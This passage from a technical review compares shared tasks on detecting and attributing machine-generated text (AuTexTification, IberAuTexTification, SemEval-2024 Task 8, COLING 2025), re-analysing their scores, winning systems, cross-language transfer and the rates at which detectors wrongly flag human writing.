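| Spanish, Hybrid+ | 71.0% | 65.5% | 74.3% |
| Spanish, predictability only | Not reported | 74.0% | 76.4% |
| Spanish, RoBERTa only | Not reported | 55.0% | 55.1% |

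The rebuilt Hybrid+ roughly reproduced the original scores, coming within 1.4 points of the reported result in English and exceeding it by 3.3 in Spanish. The released code scored 11 points below the reported result in English, although it may not be the version the team used for its submission.

TALN-UPF could plausibly have missed first place with a different random seed. It beat the second-placed team by 6.8 points, but when Skurla and colleagues trained its English Hybrid+ system three times, changing only the seed, the macro-F1 averaged 79.3% with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

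In the rerun, predictability features alone scored higher than the full Hybrid+ system in both languages, and RoBERTa alone was not far above chance. Newer fine-tuned models had a similar weakness. Skurla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B detector on the competition's training data, and it reached only 76.3% in English and 67.9% in Spanish. In attribution, where the text types had appeared in training, fine-tuned models beat predictability features.

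Style statistics helped little on the new text types. Skurla and colleagues added 26 measures, such as vocabulary richness, sentence length and punctuation, to the system's other linguistic features. A classifier using only this larger set scored 42.7% in English and 52.7% in Spanish. Adding the measures to a classifier that already had the predictability scores raised its macro-F1 by at most one point.

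All of this is hindsight, since Skurla and colleagues had the test labels. A team in 2023 could not have known from ordinary validation scores that it should drop RoBERTa.

### How much of the difficulty came from the text types

The replication study also gives a fairly clean measure of how much performance drops on the new text types. The system below is an updated Hybrid with newer multilingual models. Its validation texts came from the training data, and the generators were the same throughout.

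| Subtask | Validation | Test | Change in text types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, English | 95.9% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Detection, Spanish | 95.1% | 74.7% | Yes |
| Attribution, English | 61.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Attribution, Spanish | 64.9% | 63.9% | No |

The system lost 13 points in English detection and 20 in Spanish, but almost nothing in attribution. Skurla and colleagues write that text types were kept out of training in both subtasks. The organisers describe the attribution split as random, which fits the stable attribution scores better.

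Gritsai and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual DeBERTa on AuTexTification data and report an F1 of 94.1% in English and 93.3% in Spanish. They list 65,900 texts, which matches the size of the competition's training portion, and name only the three text types in that portion. The scores therefore almost certainly come from text types the model was trained on, and don't show how well it detects machine-generated text in new ones.

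Reviews and news differ from tweets, how-to articles and legal documents in topic, tone, length and the collections they came from, so the split cannot show which property of the new texts caused the losses. The organisers also tried only one division of the five types, and another might have been easier or harder.

AuTexTification also cannot show how well detectors handle new generators, because the same six models wrote the training and test texts with the same sampling settings. Each model chose its next token only from the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability, and a temperature of 0.7 further favoured the most likely tokens. Both settings make text more predictable whatever its subject. Features that measure predictability may therefore have worked on reviews and news partly because the settings never changed, and they could work less well on text from a model with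 different settings.

### English and Spanish

The winner scored ten points lower in Spanish than in English, and 11 English entries beat the best Spanish one. Sarvazyan and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from something in the languages themselves or from English having more and better language models.

Other results make it unlikely that Spanish machine text is harder to recognise than English machine text. The best baseline scored higher in Spanish (68.5%) than in English (65.8%). Gritsai and colleagues' detector did almost equally well in both languages on text types it was trained on. The best attribution score was also slightly higher in Spanish.

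The replication study supports the explanation based on model quality. One of its systems, which combined linguistic features with predictability scores from GPT-2 models, reached 87.7% in English and 77.9% in Spanish. When Skurla and colleagues replaced the GPT-2 models with four newer multilingual ones and kept the same features, the scores were 88.9% and 86.7%, which nearly closed the gap. However, one of the four was BLOOM-1.7B, which had generated some of the test texts. A model is likely to assign unusually high probabilities to its own output, so part of the improvement may not carry over to text from other generators.

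The two test sets also differed. The English reviews came from Amazon, while the Spanish ones came from other collections, including one of hotel reviews. About 61% of the Spanish reviews were machine-generated, compared with 53% of the English ones. A strict comparison of the languages would need test sets with matching sources and the same proportion of machine-generated text.

### Naming the generator

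The team Drocks won the attribution subtask in both languages by combining five fine-tuned transformers. Its macro-F1 was 62.5% in English and 65.4% in Spanish, only a few points above a single fine-tuned transformer (60.4% and 61.3%). Systems mostly confused models from the same family, such as two sizes of BLOOM, and recognised text-davinci-003 most reliably. Tweets were the hardest text type, and no system reached 50% on them.

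Sarvazyan and colleagues conclude that identifying which model wrote a text of a familiar type is harder than detecting machine-generated text of a new type. Raw scores are lower for attribution, but guessing also scores lower there, at about 17% with six models compared with 50% for detection with two labels. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the best English systems score 0.55 for attribution and 0.62 for detection. The best Spanish systems score 0.58 and 0.42, so on this scale detection is harder in Spanish.

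### IberAuTexTification 2024: six languages

The second edition added Portuguese, Catalan, Basque and Galician. *Overview of IberAuTexTification at IberLEF 2024* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 168,000 texts of seven types. Teams trained on literary texts, news, reviews, tweets and Wikipedia articles, and were tested on how-to articles and chat messages. The six generators were newer: GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Cohere's Command and AI21's Jurassic-2 Ultra. As in 2023, all the generators appeared in both the training and test sets.

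The organisers had first tried smaller models, but most of these failed in Catalan, Basque and Galician. The models produced text in Spanish or Portuguese instead, or responded with an apology for not knowing the language.

Twenty-one teams submitted 54 runs for detection.

| System | Macro-F1, all languages |
|---|---|
| Winner: three multilingual transformers combined | 80.5% |
| Second-placed team | 76.6% |
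| Baseline: LLMixtic, probabilities from four Llama 2 models | 69.8% |
| Baseline: word and character counts | 67.7% |
| Baseline: fine-tuned multilingual DeBERTa | 61.5% |

The winner's score almost equals the English winner's in 2023, but the two scores don't measure progress because the languages, generators and text types had all changed. Only 11 of the 54 runs beat the word-count baseline. As in the first edition, systems labelled too many human texts as machine-generated. They did better on how-to articles than on chat messages, which were shorter, and about equally well on text from all six generators.

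The organisers used multilingual DeBERTa as a baseline. Gritsai and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of passes and report an F1 of 96.4% on the competition's data, 35 points higher than the organisers' result. The most likely reason for the gap is that Gritsai and colleagues again tested on text types the model had seen in training.

For each language, the organisers report only the spread of scores across submissions. The median macro-F1 was close to 63% for most languages. Galician had the lowest median, about 57%, and scores for Basque varied much more than those for the other languages. Sarvazyan and colleagues take this as proof that, even with similar amounts of training data, detection is harder in these two languages, which have fewer texts and tools, but their own counts give reasons for doubt.

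| Language | All texts collected | How-to articles | Chat: human | Chat: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37,900 | 5,500 | 2,500 | 2,800 |
| Spanish | 33,900 | 4,800 | 2,500 | 2,700 |
| Portuguese | 32,400 | 4,700 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Catalan | 26,700 | 4,600 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Basque | 22,100 | 4,100 | 700 | 1,900 |
| Galician | 14,800 | 0 | 400 | 1,400 |

The organisers found no usable how-to articles in Galician, so the Galician test contained only chat messages, the harder of the two text types. Machine texts outnumbered human ones by more than three to one, so random guessing yields a macro-F1 of about 46% instead of 50%. These two differences together could account for the whole six-point deficit. The organisers also collected less than half as many texts in Galician as in English.

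Quality may also have differed. For Galician and Basque reviews, the organisers trained a classifier on examples machine-translated from English and used it to search general web text. They then kept only texts containing three exclamation marks in a row, because these were more often real reviews. This left a narrow sample of how people write reviews in those languages.

In attribution, the best of seven teams reached 52.3%, against 46.5% for the best baseline. This time the organisers held out text types in both subtasks, but they also changed the generators and languages, so the drop from the 2023 score can't be attributed to any one change. Basque, one of the two languages supposedly difficult for detection, had the best attribution results.

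The competition did not test how well detectors transfer from one language to another, because every language in the test also appeared in training. Macko and Kopal (2025) make this criticism in *CEAID*, but they attribute the problem to the competition handling each language individually, which is not quite right. The organisers mixed all six languages in one dataset, and the winner used a single multilingual system, although some teams trained a separate model for each language. SemEval-2024 Task 8 and the COLING 2025 multilingual task did test unseen languages. Macko and Kopal considered these too few, and their own study of Central European languages systematically varied the training languages.

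## SemEval-2024 Task 8: new generators, new text types and new languages

SemEval-2024 Task 8 went further than AuTexTification by adding new generators and new languages to the test, as well as new types of text. Teams were not told in advance which generators and languages would be added. The competition had three subtasks and four rankings. In the first subtask, teams labelled texts as human-written or machine-generated, in separate English and multilingual tracks. In the second, they identified the generator of a text, with "human" as one of the options. In the third, they located the word at which a model had taken over from a human writer.

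Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) describe the data in *M4GT-Bench*. They started with M4, their group's earlier collection of human texts and machine counterparts, and added GPT-4 texts, German, Italian, Arabic news, and student essays from a dataset called OUTFOX. M4 had several machine versions of each human text, so they added about 51,000 more human texts to balance the classes. They removed stray line breaks, reference marks and web addresses from these extra texts because these can reveal that a text is human-written.

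### What was new in each test

The English track's training set contained machine texts from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, a Cohere model and the open model Dolly-v2. Texts from BLOOMz, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, appeared only in the track's development and test sets.

| Ranking | Training | Development | Test | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine, English | Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv abstracts, peer reviews; four generators; about 120,000 texts | Same text types; BLOOMz; 5,000 texts | Student essays; six generators; 34,272 texts | Student essays, GPT-4 |
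| Human or machine, multilingual | English, Chinese, Urdu, Bulgarian, Indonesian; about 158,000 texts | Russian, Arabic, German; 4,000 texts | English, Arabic, German, Italian; 42,300 texts | Italian; English essays; Arabic and German news; Jais and an Italian version of Llama 2 |
| Naming the generator | Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv; five generators and human; 71,023 texts | Peer reviews; 3,000 texts | Student essays; same six labels; 18,000 texts | Student essays |
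| Finding the boundary | Peer reviews continued by ChatGPT; 3,649 texts | Same; 505 texts | Peer reviews and student essays; ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2; 11,123 texts | Student essays, GPT-4, Llama 2 |

The tests contained less new material than this list might suggest. In the English track, GPT-4 wrote one in six of the machine essays, while the four training generators wrote two thirds. Two thirds of the multilingual test was in English. The other third was in Arabic, German and Italian. It tested transfer between languages, because none of the three was in the training set, although Arabic and German were in the development set. The multilingual test included no Chinese, Urdu, Bulgarian, Indonesian or Russian.

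The English training and development sets included peer reviews, but the corresponding test set did not. The results therefore don't show how reliably the detectors recognise a review written entirely by a model. Reviews appeared in a test set only in the boundary subtask, where they made up 64% of the texts.

### The rankings

| Ranking | Teams ranked | Teams above baseline | Baseline | Winner | Second | Third |
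|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 15 | 88.47% | Genaios, 96.88% | USTC-BUPT, 96.10% | mail6djj, 95.76% |
| Multilingual | 57 | 17 | 80.89% | USTC-BUPT, 95.99% | FI Group, 95.85% | KInIT, 95.00% |
| Naming the generator | 70 | 20 | 74.61% | AISPACE, 90.85% | Unibuc-NLP, 86.96% | USTC-BUPT, 84.33% |
| Finding the boundary | 30 | 11 | 21.54 words | TM-TREK, 15.68 words | AIpom, 15.94 words | USTC-BUPT, 17.70 words |

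The first three rows give accuracy. The last row gives the average distance between the predicted and true boundaries, so lower is better. An English entry from the team dianchi reached 97.53% accuracy but was unofficial because its file had the wrong name.

Scores varied widely. In English, the tenth-placed team scored 91%, the twentieth 87%, and teams in the middle of the table about 75%. Labelling every essay as machine-generated would have scored 52.5%, and the entry in 117th place has exactly the figures this would produce. Wang and colleagues conclude in their overview that all systems improved on the baseline in detection and in naming the generator, but in the overview's own rankings most teams finished below it.

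### How the winning systems worked

Genaios, a team made up of three AuTexTification organisers, won the English track with an approach similar to AuTexTification's winning system. Both systems record token probabilities and entropy, but Genaios takes them from four versions of Llama 2 instead of GPT-2. It then trains a small transformer on these sequences to distinguish human from machine text.

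USTC-BUPT was the only team to finish in the top three of all four rankings. Its English system is a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a second output that predicts the text's domain. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient from this output, so the shared part of the network learns features that reveal less about the domain. The system therefore has to classify text as human or machine using features that work across domains. This improved on the RoBERTa baseline by about eight percentage points.

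For the multilingual track, USTC-BUPT first identified the language of each text. It then classified English texts using the internal representations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and texts in other languages using a fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model. *FI Group at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Ben-fares, Zaratiana and colleagues, 2024) describes the runner-up's architecture as syntactically motivated. The system combines several layers of XLM-R and labels each token as human or machine, and is meant to rely more on style than on meaning.

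The third-placed system, which Spiegel and Macko (2024) describe in *KInIT at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, classified texts by voting in two steps. It first combined entropy, token rank and Binoculars into one prediction, which then counted as one vote alongside the votes of two fine-tuned models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B. Each component had a separate threshold for each known language.

The organisers credit the best results to large language models, ensembles and data augmentation, and say that the best systems in every subtask used large language models. The evidence for this is mixed. Fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and XLM-R, which are much smaller, came second in the two detection tracks, less than one point behind the winners. The overview lists the winner of the boundary subtask as using only smaller pretrained models. KInIT's ensemble, which included two seven-billion-parameter models, came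 third in the multilingual track but 77th in the English track.

### Human essays flagged as machine-generated

Two mid-table English entries, from xiangrunli and roywang, both had a recall of 99.97%, a precision of 68.23% and an accuracy of 75.54%. The test contained 18,000 machine essays and 16,272 human ones, so each system missed about five of the machine essays and wrongly flagged about 8,400 of the human ones, or roughly half.

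The same calculation gives the false positive rate of any ranked system, which the organisers did not report.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: Genaios, first | 96.88% | 96.11% | 98.03% | 4.4% |
| English: PetKaz, 12th | 90.51% | 85.54% | 98.59% | 18.4% |
| English: flash, 15th | 88.68% | 82.39% | 99.77% | 23.6% |
| English: baseline | 88.47% | 93.36% | 84.02% | 6.6% |
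| English: xiangrunli and roywang, 60th and 61st | 75.54% | 68.23% | 99.97% | 51.5% |
| Multilingual: USTC-BUPT, first | 95.99% | 94.93% | 97.53% | 5.7% |
| Multilingual: KInIT, third | 95.00% | 92.95% | 97.86% | 8.1% |
| Multilingual: baseline | 80.89% | 73.45% | 99.30% | 39.3% |

More than 100 of the 124 English entries mistook human essays for machine-generated ones more often than the reverse. Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts both errors equally. The 15th-placed system narrowly beat the baseline on accuracy but misclassified more than three times as many human essays. In *PetKaz at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, Petukhova, Kazakov and Kochmar (2024) cite their accuracy of 0.91 as evidence that their approach generalises to unseen models and domains. Their system recognised almost all the machine essays but misclassified nearly one human essay in five.

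The precision figures also depend on the share of essays that are machine-generated, which was 53% in this test. If that share were 10%, a mid-table system with the error rates above would be correct for only 18% of the essays it flagged.

Part of the problem was the threshold for labeling a text as machine-generated. Spiegel and Macko's fine-tuned multilingual DeBERTa had an ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the multilingual test but an accuracy of only 89%. It ranked machine texts above human ones almost perfectly, so a better threshold would have prevented many of its errors. With one version of Mistral-7B, labeling a text as machine-generated only at a probability of 1 raised accuracy from 93% to 97%, which would have been enough to win the track. Spiegel and Macko noticed this only after the test labels came out, and found nothing in the development results that would have justified such a strict threshold.

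### Leaving out one generator or language at a time

The detectors tested in *M4GT-Bench* erred in the same direction. Wang and colleagues trained them on all but one generator or language, then tested them on the one left out. They used RoBERTa for English and XLM-R for the multilingual data.

| Left out of training | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English data: nothing (random split) | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
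| English data: GPT-4 | 70.8% | 100% | 79.4% |
| English data: BLOOMz | 60.3% | 60.2% | 60.3% |
| Multilingual data: nothing (random split) | 91.5% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Multilingual data: Arabic | 88.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| Multilingual data: Italian | 75.2% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Multilingual data: German | 66.2% | 98.3% | 73.6% |
| Multilingual data: Bulgarian | 51.4% | 100% | 52.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores in English to unfamiliar generators. That explanation fits the results for BLOOMz, where the detector missed 40% of the machine texts, but not those for GPT-4, where it caught every machine text and misclassified only human ones.

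The human texts are a likelier cause of the false alarms. The researchers had cleaned the extra human texts used in the test, but the training data appears to have contained only M4's original human texts, without that cleaning. The detector may have learned to recognise human writing partly by formatting that the cleaned texts lacked. Machine texts would also have outnumbered human ones by about five to one in training, which encourages a detector to label texts as machine-generated. Either problem would explain the false alarms even if the detector had no difficulty recognising GPT-4.

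The researchers suggest that detectors do badly on a new language when the training languages are only distantly related to it. They give Bulgarian and Russian as examples, where accuracy was barely above 50%. But both are Slavic, and each was in the training data when the other was left out, so distance between languages can't be the whole explanation. The sources and generators also differed between languages, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

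The choice of test languages probably raised the competition's scores. In this experiment, scores were higher for Arabic, German and Italian than for Bulgarian, Indonesian and Russian, which the organisers used only for training or development. KInIT's system was most accurate on Italian, the language its developers had no data for, and less accurate on German and Arabic.

### How far the top scores support transfer

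The organisers did not publish scores by generator or language, but the totals put lower bounds on them. Genaios missed about 355 machine essays. Even if GPT-4 had written all of them, the system would have caught 88% of the GPT-4 essays. USTC-BUPT made about 1,700 errors in the multilingual test. Even if all of them were outside English, its accuracy on Arabic, German and Italian combined would have been 88%. So the best systems did transfer to unfamiliar material. The total is a weak guide to accuracy on Arabic alone, because all 1,700 errors could be among the 2,100 Arabic texts.

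Teams had little chance to tune their systems to the test. They did not know that it would contain essays, GPT-4 text or Italian, and they received no scores during the test phase. However, they had the unlabelled texts for about three weeks, long enough to see that the texts were student essays and to adjust a threshold if a system flagged an implausible share of them as machine-generated. Spiegel and Macko say the rules barred outside training data, but the organisers list one team as having used some.

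Wang and colleagues write that they released the development set's labels only after the competition, but Spiegel and Macko used them before the deadline to train some systems and set thresholds. The labels covered German and Arabic, so Italian was the only test language for which teams had no labelled examples.

Development scores were a poor guide to the test results. Spiegel and Macko's multilingual DeBERTa rose from 70% on the development set to 89% on the test, and XLM-R-large from 73% to 88%. The test was probably easier for such systems because most of it was in English, while the development set had only languages missing from training. A system with a separate model for each language scored 99% in development, partly because it had trained on the same texts, but 58% on the test. Its developers suspected overfitting and did not rely on it. For the same reason, they held back a version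 of their main system that turned out to be slightly better than the one they submitted.

The top score in a field of 124 shows that some system could handle the new essays, but a school choosing a detector beforehand would not have known which one. Success on these essays also did not guarantee success elsewhere. At IberAuTexTification later that year, a baseline that also used probabilities from four Llama 2 models reached a macro-F1 of only 69.8%. These 2024 results are for models from 2022 and 2023, and the best English score fell to a macro-F1 of 83.07% in the continuation that Wang and colleagues built from new sources for COLING 2025.

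### Naming the generator of an essay

In this subtask, only the text type changed between training and test. The texts came from the same five generators and human writers, with nearly equal numbers from each of the six sources, so guessing would score about 17%. The winner, AISPACE, combined several fine-tuned models, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, and weighted each by how well it recognised each generator. Both AISPACE and the runner-up, Unibuc-NLP, added training texts from the detection subtask. USTC-BUPT first separated human from machine text, then identified the generator while treating ChatGPT and Cohere as one class, and finally told those two apart.

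How well a detector handled a new text type depended heavily on the type. For *M4GT-Bench*, Wang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier with seven labels, including one for GPT-4. Its accuracy was 97% on a random split. When the tested text type was left out of training, accuracy was 78% on essays and only 37% on arXiv abstracts. Essays gave the best accuracy of the six held-out text types, though not the best macro-F1. A competition that tested on abstracts might have led to a much more pessimistic conclusion.

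The task is also hard for people. Postdocs and doctoral students in language processing saw five examples and then chose among four sources for each text. They were right 21% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. But they had only about one example per source to learn from, far less preparation than any detector had.

### Finding where the machine takes over

For the boundary subtask, the organisers gave a model the opening of a human text and asked it to continue. The prompt also contained the paper's title and abstract for a peer review, or the assignment for an essay. The human part made up 0% to 50% of the words. Systems had to predict the position of the first machine-written word.

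Most teams looked for the boundary by labelling each token as human or machine. TM-TREK won by averaging the outputs of several XLNet models trained with different random seeds. AIpom used a Mistral model to insert a marker at the predicted boundary, then gave the marked text to a second model that labelled the tokens. It averaged the second model's prediction with that of another labelling model.

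*M4GT-Bench* reports how much a change of generator matters here. The figures are the average errors in words of a fine-tuned DeBERTa v3.

| Generator of the training reviews | ChatGPT reviews | Llama 2 7B reviews | Full competition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.6 | 0.7 | 32.4 |
| Both | 2.6 | 0.6 | 15.6 |

When the text type stayed the same, switching to an unfamiliar generator raised the error from about one or two words to between 15 and 25. Adding Llama 2 reviews to the training data reduced the error on the full test to 15.6 words, almost exactly the winning team's score.

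The organisers' baseline probably had this advantage too. Its error of 21.54 words matches the result in *M4GT-Bench* for a Longformer, a transformer for long texts, trained on both generators. The same model trained only on ChatGPT reviews, as the teams' models were, had an error of 25.14 words. Fifteen teams beat that figure, while 11 beat the official baseline.

Only 14% of the test set consisted of peer reviews continued by ChatGPT, the kind of text in the training set. This may explain why the average error of the team TueSents rose from below half a word on the development set to 59 words on the test set. An average error is also hard to interpret, because a system could find most boundaries exactly and miss a few by hundreds of words.

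The task covers only mixed texts in which the human part comes first and there is at most one boundary. Wang and colleagues defend this design by arguing that people often give a model an opening to complete, and that heavily revising a machine text may be a legitimate use of the tool. The task excludes essays in which a student has asked a chatbot to rewrite the middle or correct the whole, whereas PAN's 2025 competition distinguished six kinds of mixed authorship.

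## The COLING 2025 multilingual task: a test set built from new sources

SemEval's organisers kept student essays and GPT-4 out of the training data, but took their test texts from the same collection. For the successor, GenAI Content Detection Task 1 at COLING 2025, they took the test texts from other collections. In both the English and multilingual tracks, teams only had to decide whether a person or a machine wrote each text. On the final leaderboards, 14 of 35 teams beat the baseline in English and seven of 25 did in the multilingual track.

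### Where the texts came from

| | Training and development | Dev-test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | HC3, M4GT-Bench, MAGE; 872,525 texts | RAID, LLM-DetectAIve; 32,557 texts | CUDRT, IELTS essays, NLPeer, PeerSum, MixSet; 73,941 texts |
| Multilingual | The same three; 962,977 texts in nine languages | MULTITuDE; 74,081 texts in 11 languages | 29 sources; 151,425 texts in 15 languages |

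HC3 pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. MAGE covers 27 generators, many of them older open models such as OPT and FLAN-T5. Wang and colleagues combined these two with an enlarged M4GT-Bench before making the random split, but did not check for near-duplicates between the datasets. All three draw on Reddit, so the development set may contain near-copies of some training texts.

The dev-test set let teams try their systems on other collections before the final test. In its English portion, every human text came from RAID and every machine text from LLM-DetectAIve, so a system could do well by telling the two collections apart. LLM-DetectAIve also includes human-written texts that a model then polished, and the organisers labelled these as machine-generated.

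The ban on outside data was a severe restriction in the multilingual track because about 91% of the training texts were in English, while the test contained no English. Chinese made up more than half of the non-English training texts. According to the COLING task page, the organisers removed some rows from the test sets during the competition after participants pointed out problems.

### The baseline on the three sets

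The organisers' baselines were a fine-tuned RoBERTa for English and XLM-R for the multilingual track.

| Set | Share of machine texts | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, development | 62% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| English, dev-test | 59% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| English, test | 53% | 74.9% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual, development | 62% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Multilingual, dev-test | 89% | 84.7% | 65.5% |
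| Multilingual, test | 51% | 74.7% | 74.2% |

In English, accuracy and macro-F1 both fell by about 22 points between the random split and the final test. In the multilingual task, accuracy also fell steadily, but macro-F1 was lowest on the dev-test set and nine points higher on the test. The dev-test accuracy looks respectable only because 89.2% of the texts in that set were machine-generated, so labelling every text as machine-generated would have scored higher than the baseline did.

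Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 measures of style, such as vocabulary diversity and readability. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.80 on this competition's data and 0.97 on PAN's 2025 data, but did much worse on new text types and generators. The measures that mattered most differed markedly between the two datasets, which suggests why scores fall on new collections.

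### Advacheck's winning system in English

Advacheck, a company that develops detectors, won the English track with a macro-F1 of 83.07%. Unibuc-NLP followed with 83.01% and Fraunhofer SIT with 82.80%. Unibuc-NLP had higher accuracy than Advacheck (83.33% against 83.11%).

*Advacheck at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a DeBERTa v3 model with three output heads. The first head classifies a text as human or machine. The second identifies which of five HC3 sources it came from, and the third does the same for six M4GT-Bench sources. All three share one encoder, so training on sources also shapes the representation that the first head uses. The team trained the heads alone for one pass over the data, then the whole model for another. To classify a text, it used only the first head and labelled the text machine-generated if the score exceeded 0.92.

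The aim was to help the model distinguish a source's peculiarities from signs of machine authorship. USTC-BUPT had done the opposite at SemEval, where it trained its English system to make the text's domain harder to recognise. Both methods beat an ordinary fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how knowing a text's source affects a detector.

| Advacheck's experiments (macro-F1) | Development | Test |
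|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 63.5% | 60.9% |
| DeBERTa v3 without source heads | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| HC3 and M4GT-Bench heads | 87.3% | 81.6% |
| The same with the 0.92 threshold (submitted) | 88.0% | 83.1% |
| HC3 head only | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| M4GT-Bench head only | 91.7% | 81.1% |
| HC3, M4GT-Bench and MAGE heads | 91.4% | 79.2% |

Without the stricter threshold, the system would have come fourth. The development scores helped little in choosing the number of heads, since the submitted combination scored lowest of the four in development and highest on the test. The version with the highest development score would have come third.

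The leading systems were small by current standards. Unibuc-NLP's main model was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Fraunhofer SIT added two adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to RoBERTa. One was trained to detect machine-generated text and the other to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### English scores by source

| | All | Peer reviews | IELTS essays | CUDRT | MixSet |
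|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 73,941 | 22,777 | 24,700 | 22,978 | 3,486 |
| Share of machine texts | 53% | 54% | 54% | 47% | 83% |
| Advacheck, first | 83.1% | 97.2% | 89.9% | 67.1% | 48.0% |
| Unibuc-NLP, second | 83.3% | 94.1% | 82.6% | 75.9% | 66.7% |
| Fraunhofer SIT, third | 82.9% | 92.1% | 88.8% | 71.0% | 58.9% |
| Grape, fourth | 82.2% | 97.4% | 79.1% | 73.2% | 64.7% |
| Baseline | 74.9% | 92.2% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 62.0% |
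| nitstejasrikar, last | 57.2% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.4% | 82.3% |

These figures are accuracies. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues credit Advacheck with 83.1% on essays and 89.9% on peer reviews, but 83.1% is its score on the whole test and 89.9% is its score on essays.

Peer reviews were the easiest part of the test set and the least new. They came from a new source, but the training data already contained thousands of peer reviews, as well as text from GPT-4o, which wrote most of the machine-generated reviews in the test.

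The IELTS essays come from an English test for non-native speakers, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the machine versions. The essays account for all of Advacheck's lead over the baseline. Advacheck was 26.5 percentage points more accurate than the baseline on essays and five points more accurate on peer reviews, but less accurate on CUDRT and MixSet. It would probably not have won if the test had included fewer essays.

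CUDRT includes news and theses, among other texts. Gritsai and colleagues attribute their errors on CUDRT and MixSet to the dataset creators' rewriting and other edits. Some of the MixSet edits were meant to make machine text look human, for example by adding typing errors, links and tags.

The MixSet scores are misleading without the class balance. Of its 3,486 texts, 2,886 are machine-generated, so a system that labeled every text machine-generated would score 82.8%. No team reached that score, and the best result among teams above the baseline was 66.7%. Wang and colleagues were surprised that the lowest-ranked teams did best here. The simplest explanation is that those teams labeled almost everything machine-generated. Judging by its overall scores, the last-placed system mislabeled about 89% of the human texts in the English test.

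Advacheck's 48.0% on MixSet still shows a weakness. Even if it misjudged all 600 human texts, it must have missed at least 42% of the machine ones. However, MixSet's composition is uncertain, because Gritsai and colleagues count 1,086 machine texts and no human ones.

### Human texts flagged as machine-generated

The organisers did not report false positive rates, but the published scores contain enough information to estimate them. If a system labels $H$ human and $M$ machine texts correctly and makes $E$ errors in total, then

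$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2H}{2H+E}+\frac{2M}{2M+E}\right)$$

Accuracy gives $E$ and the sum of $H$ and $M$, and macro-F1 then shows how the correct answers divide between the two classes.

| System | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English: Advacheck, first | 6% or 17% | 26% or 17% |
| English: Unibuc-NLP, second | 26% | 8% |
| English: baseline | 45% | 7% |
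| Multilingual: Grape, first | 34% | 8% |
| Multilingual: baseline | 39% | 13% |

Swapping $H$ and $M$ leaves the formula unchanged, so there can be two solutions. For Unibuc-NLP and the English baseline, one solution would require more correctly labelled human texts than the test contained. For Advacheck both are possible, but Gritsai and colleagues write that their system labelled human texts very accurately, which makes the 6% solution more likely. In the multilingual track, the other solution would mean the systems missed about 40% of the machine texts. But the organisers report separate accuracies for nearly two thirds of those texts, and on these Grape missed 8% and the baseline 12%.

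Advacheck and Unibuc-NLP scored almost the same on the leaderboard but made very different errors. A school that used Unibuc-NLP's system would wrongly accuse far more students. Advacheck's 0.92 threshold is a likely reason for the difference.

The English baseline wrongly flagged language learners' essays as machine-generated more often than other human texts. It made about 9,000 errors on the IELTS essays but missed only about 2,900 machine texts in the whole test, so it must have flagged at least 6,100 of the 11,382 human essays, or 54%. For the other human texts in the test, the rate was at most 41%. Wang and colleagues suggest that systems struggled because native speakers wrote the essays in the training data. The high rate of false positives on the IELTS essays fits that explanation and matches the earlier finding that commercial detectors flagged many TOEFL essays.

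### Grape's winning system and Nota AI's separate route

The team Grape won the multilingual track with a macro-F1 of 79.16%, ahead of rockstart (75.57%) and Nota AI (75.32%). *Grape at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Doan and Inui, 2025) describes the winning system, an ensemble of two small language models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). Using a single graphics card, the team fine-tuned each model separately and combined their outputs with learned weights. On the dev-test set, the ensemble's macro-F1 was 73.9%, only one point above Qwen2.5 alone. The paper does not report the single models' scores on the test set, so it is unknown how much combining them helped there.

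Grape's English system took a majority vote between two small language models and a classifier based on style measures such as readability and sentence length. The language models read only the first 256 tokens, while the classifier used the whole text. The system's macro-F1 fell from 92.3% on the dev-test set to 81.9% on the test set, where it came fourth. For the multilingual track, the team left out the style measures because the tools for computing them were inconsistent or missing in other languages.

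Nota AI, a Korean company, designed its system for languages absent from the training data. To measure the problem, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Nota AI at GenAI Detection Task 1*, first fine-tuned a multilingual model called E5-large on all the training data. It scored an F1 of 98.1% on the non-English part of the development set, compared with 79.7% when trained only on English. An earlier study of 11 languages, *MULTITuDE* (2023), similarly found that training on several languages transferred better to new ones than training on a single language, and that English was a particularly poor choice of single language.

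The Nota AI system identifies the language of a text and then sends it down one of two routes:

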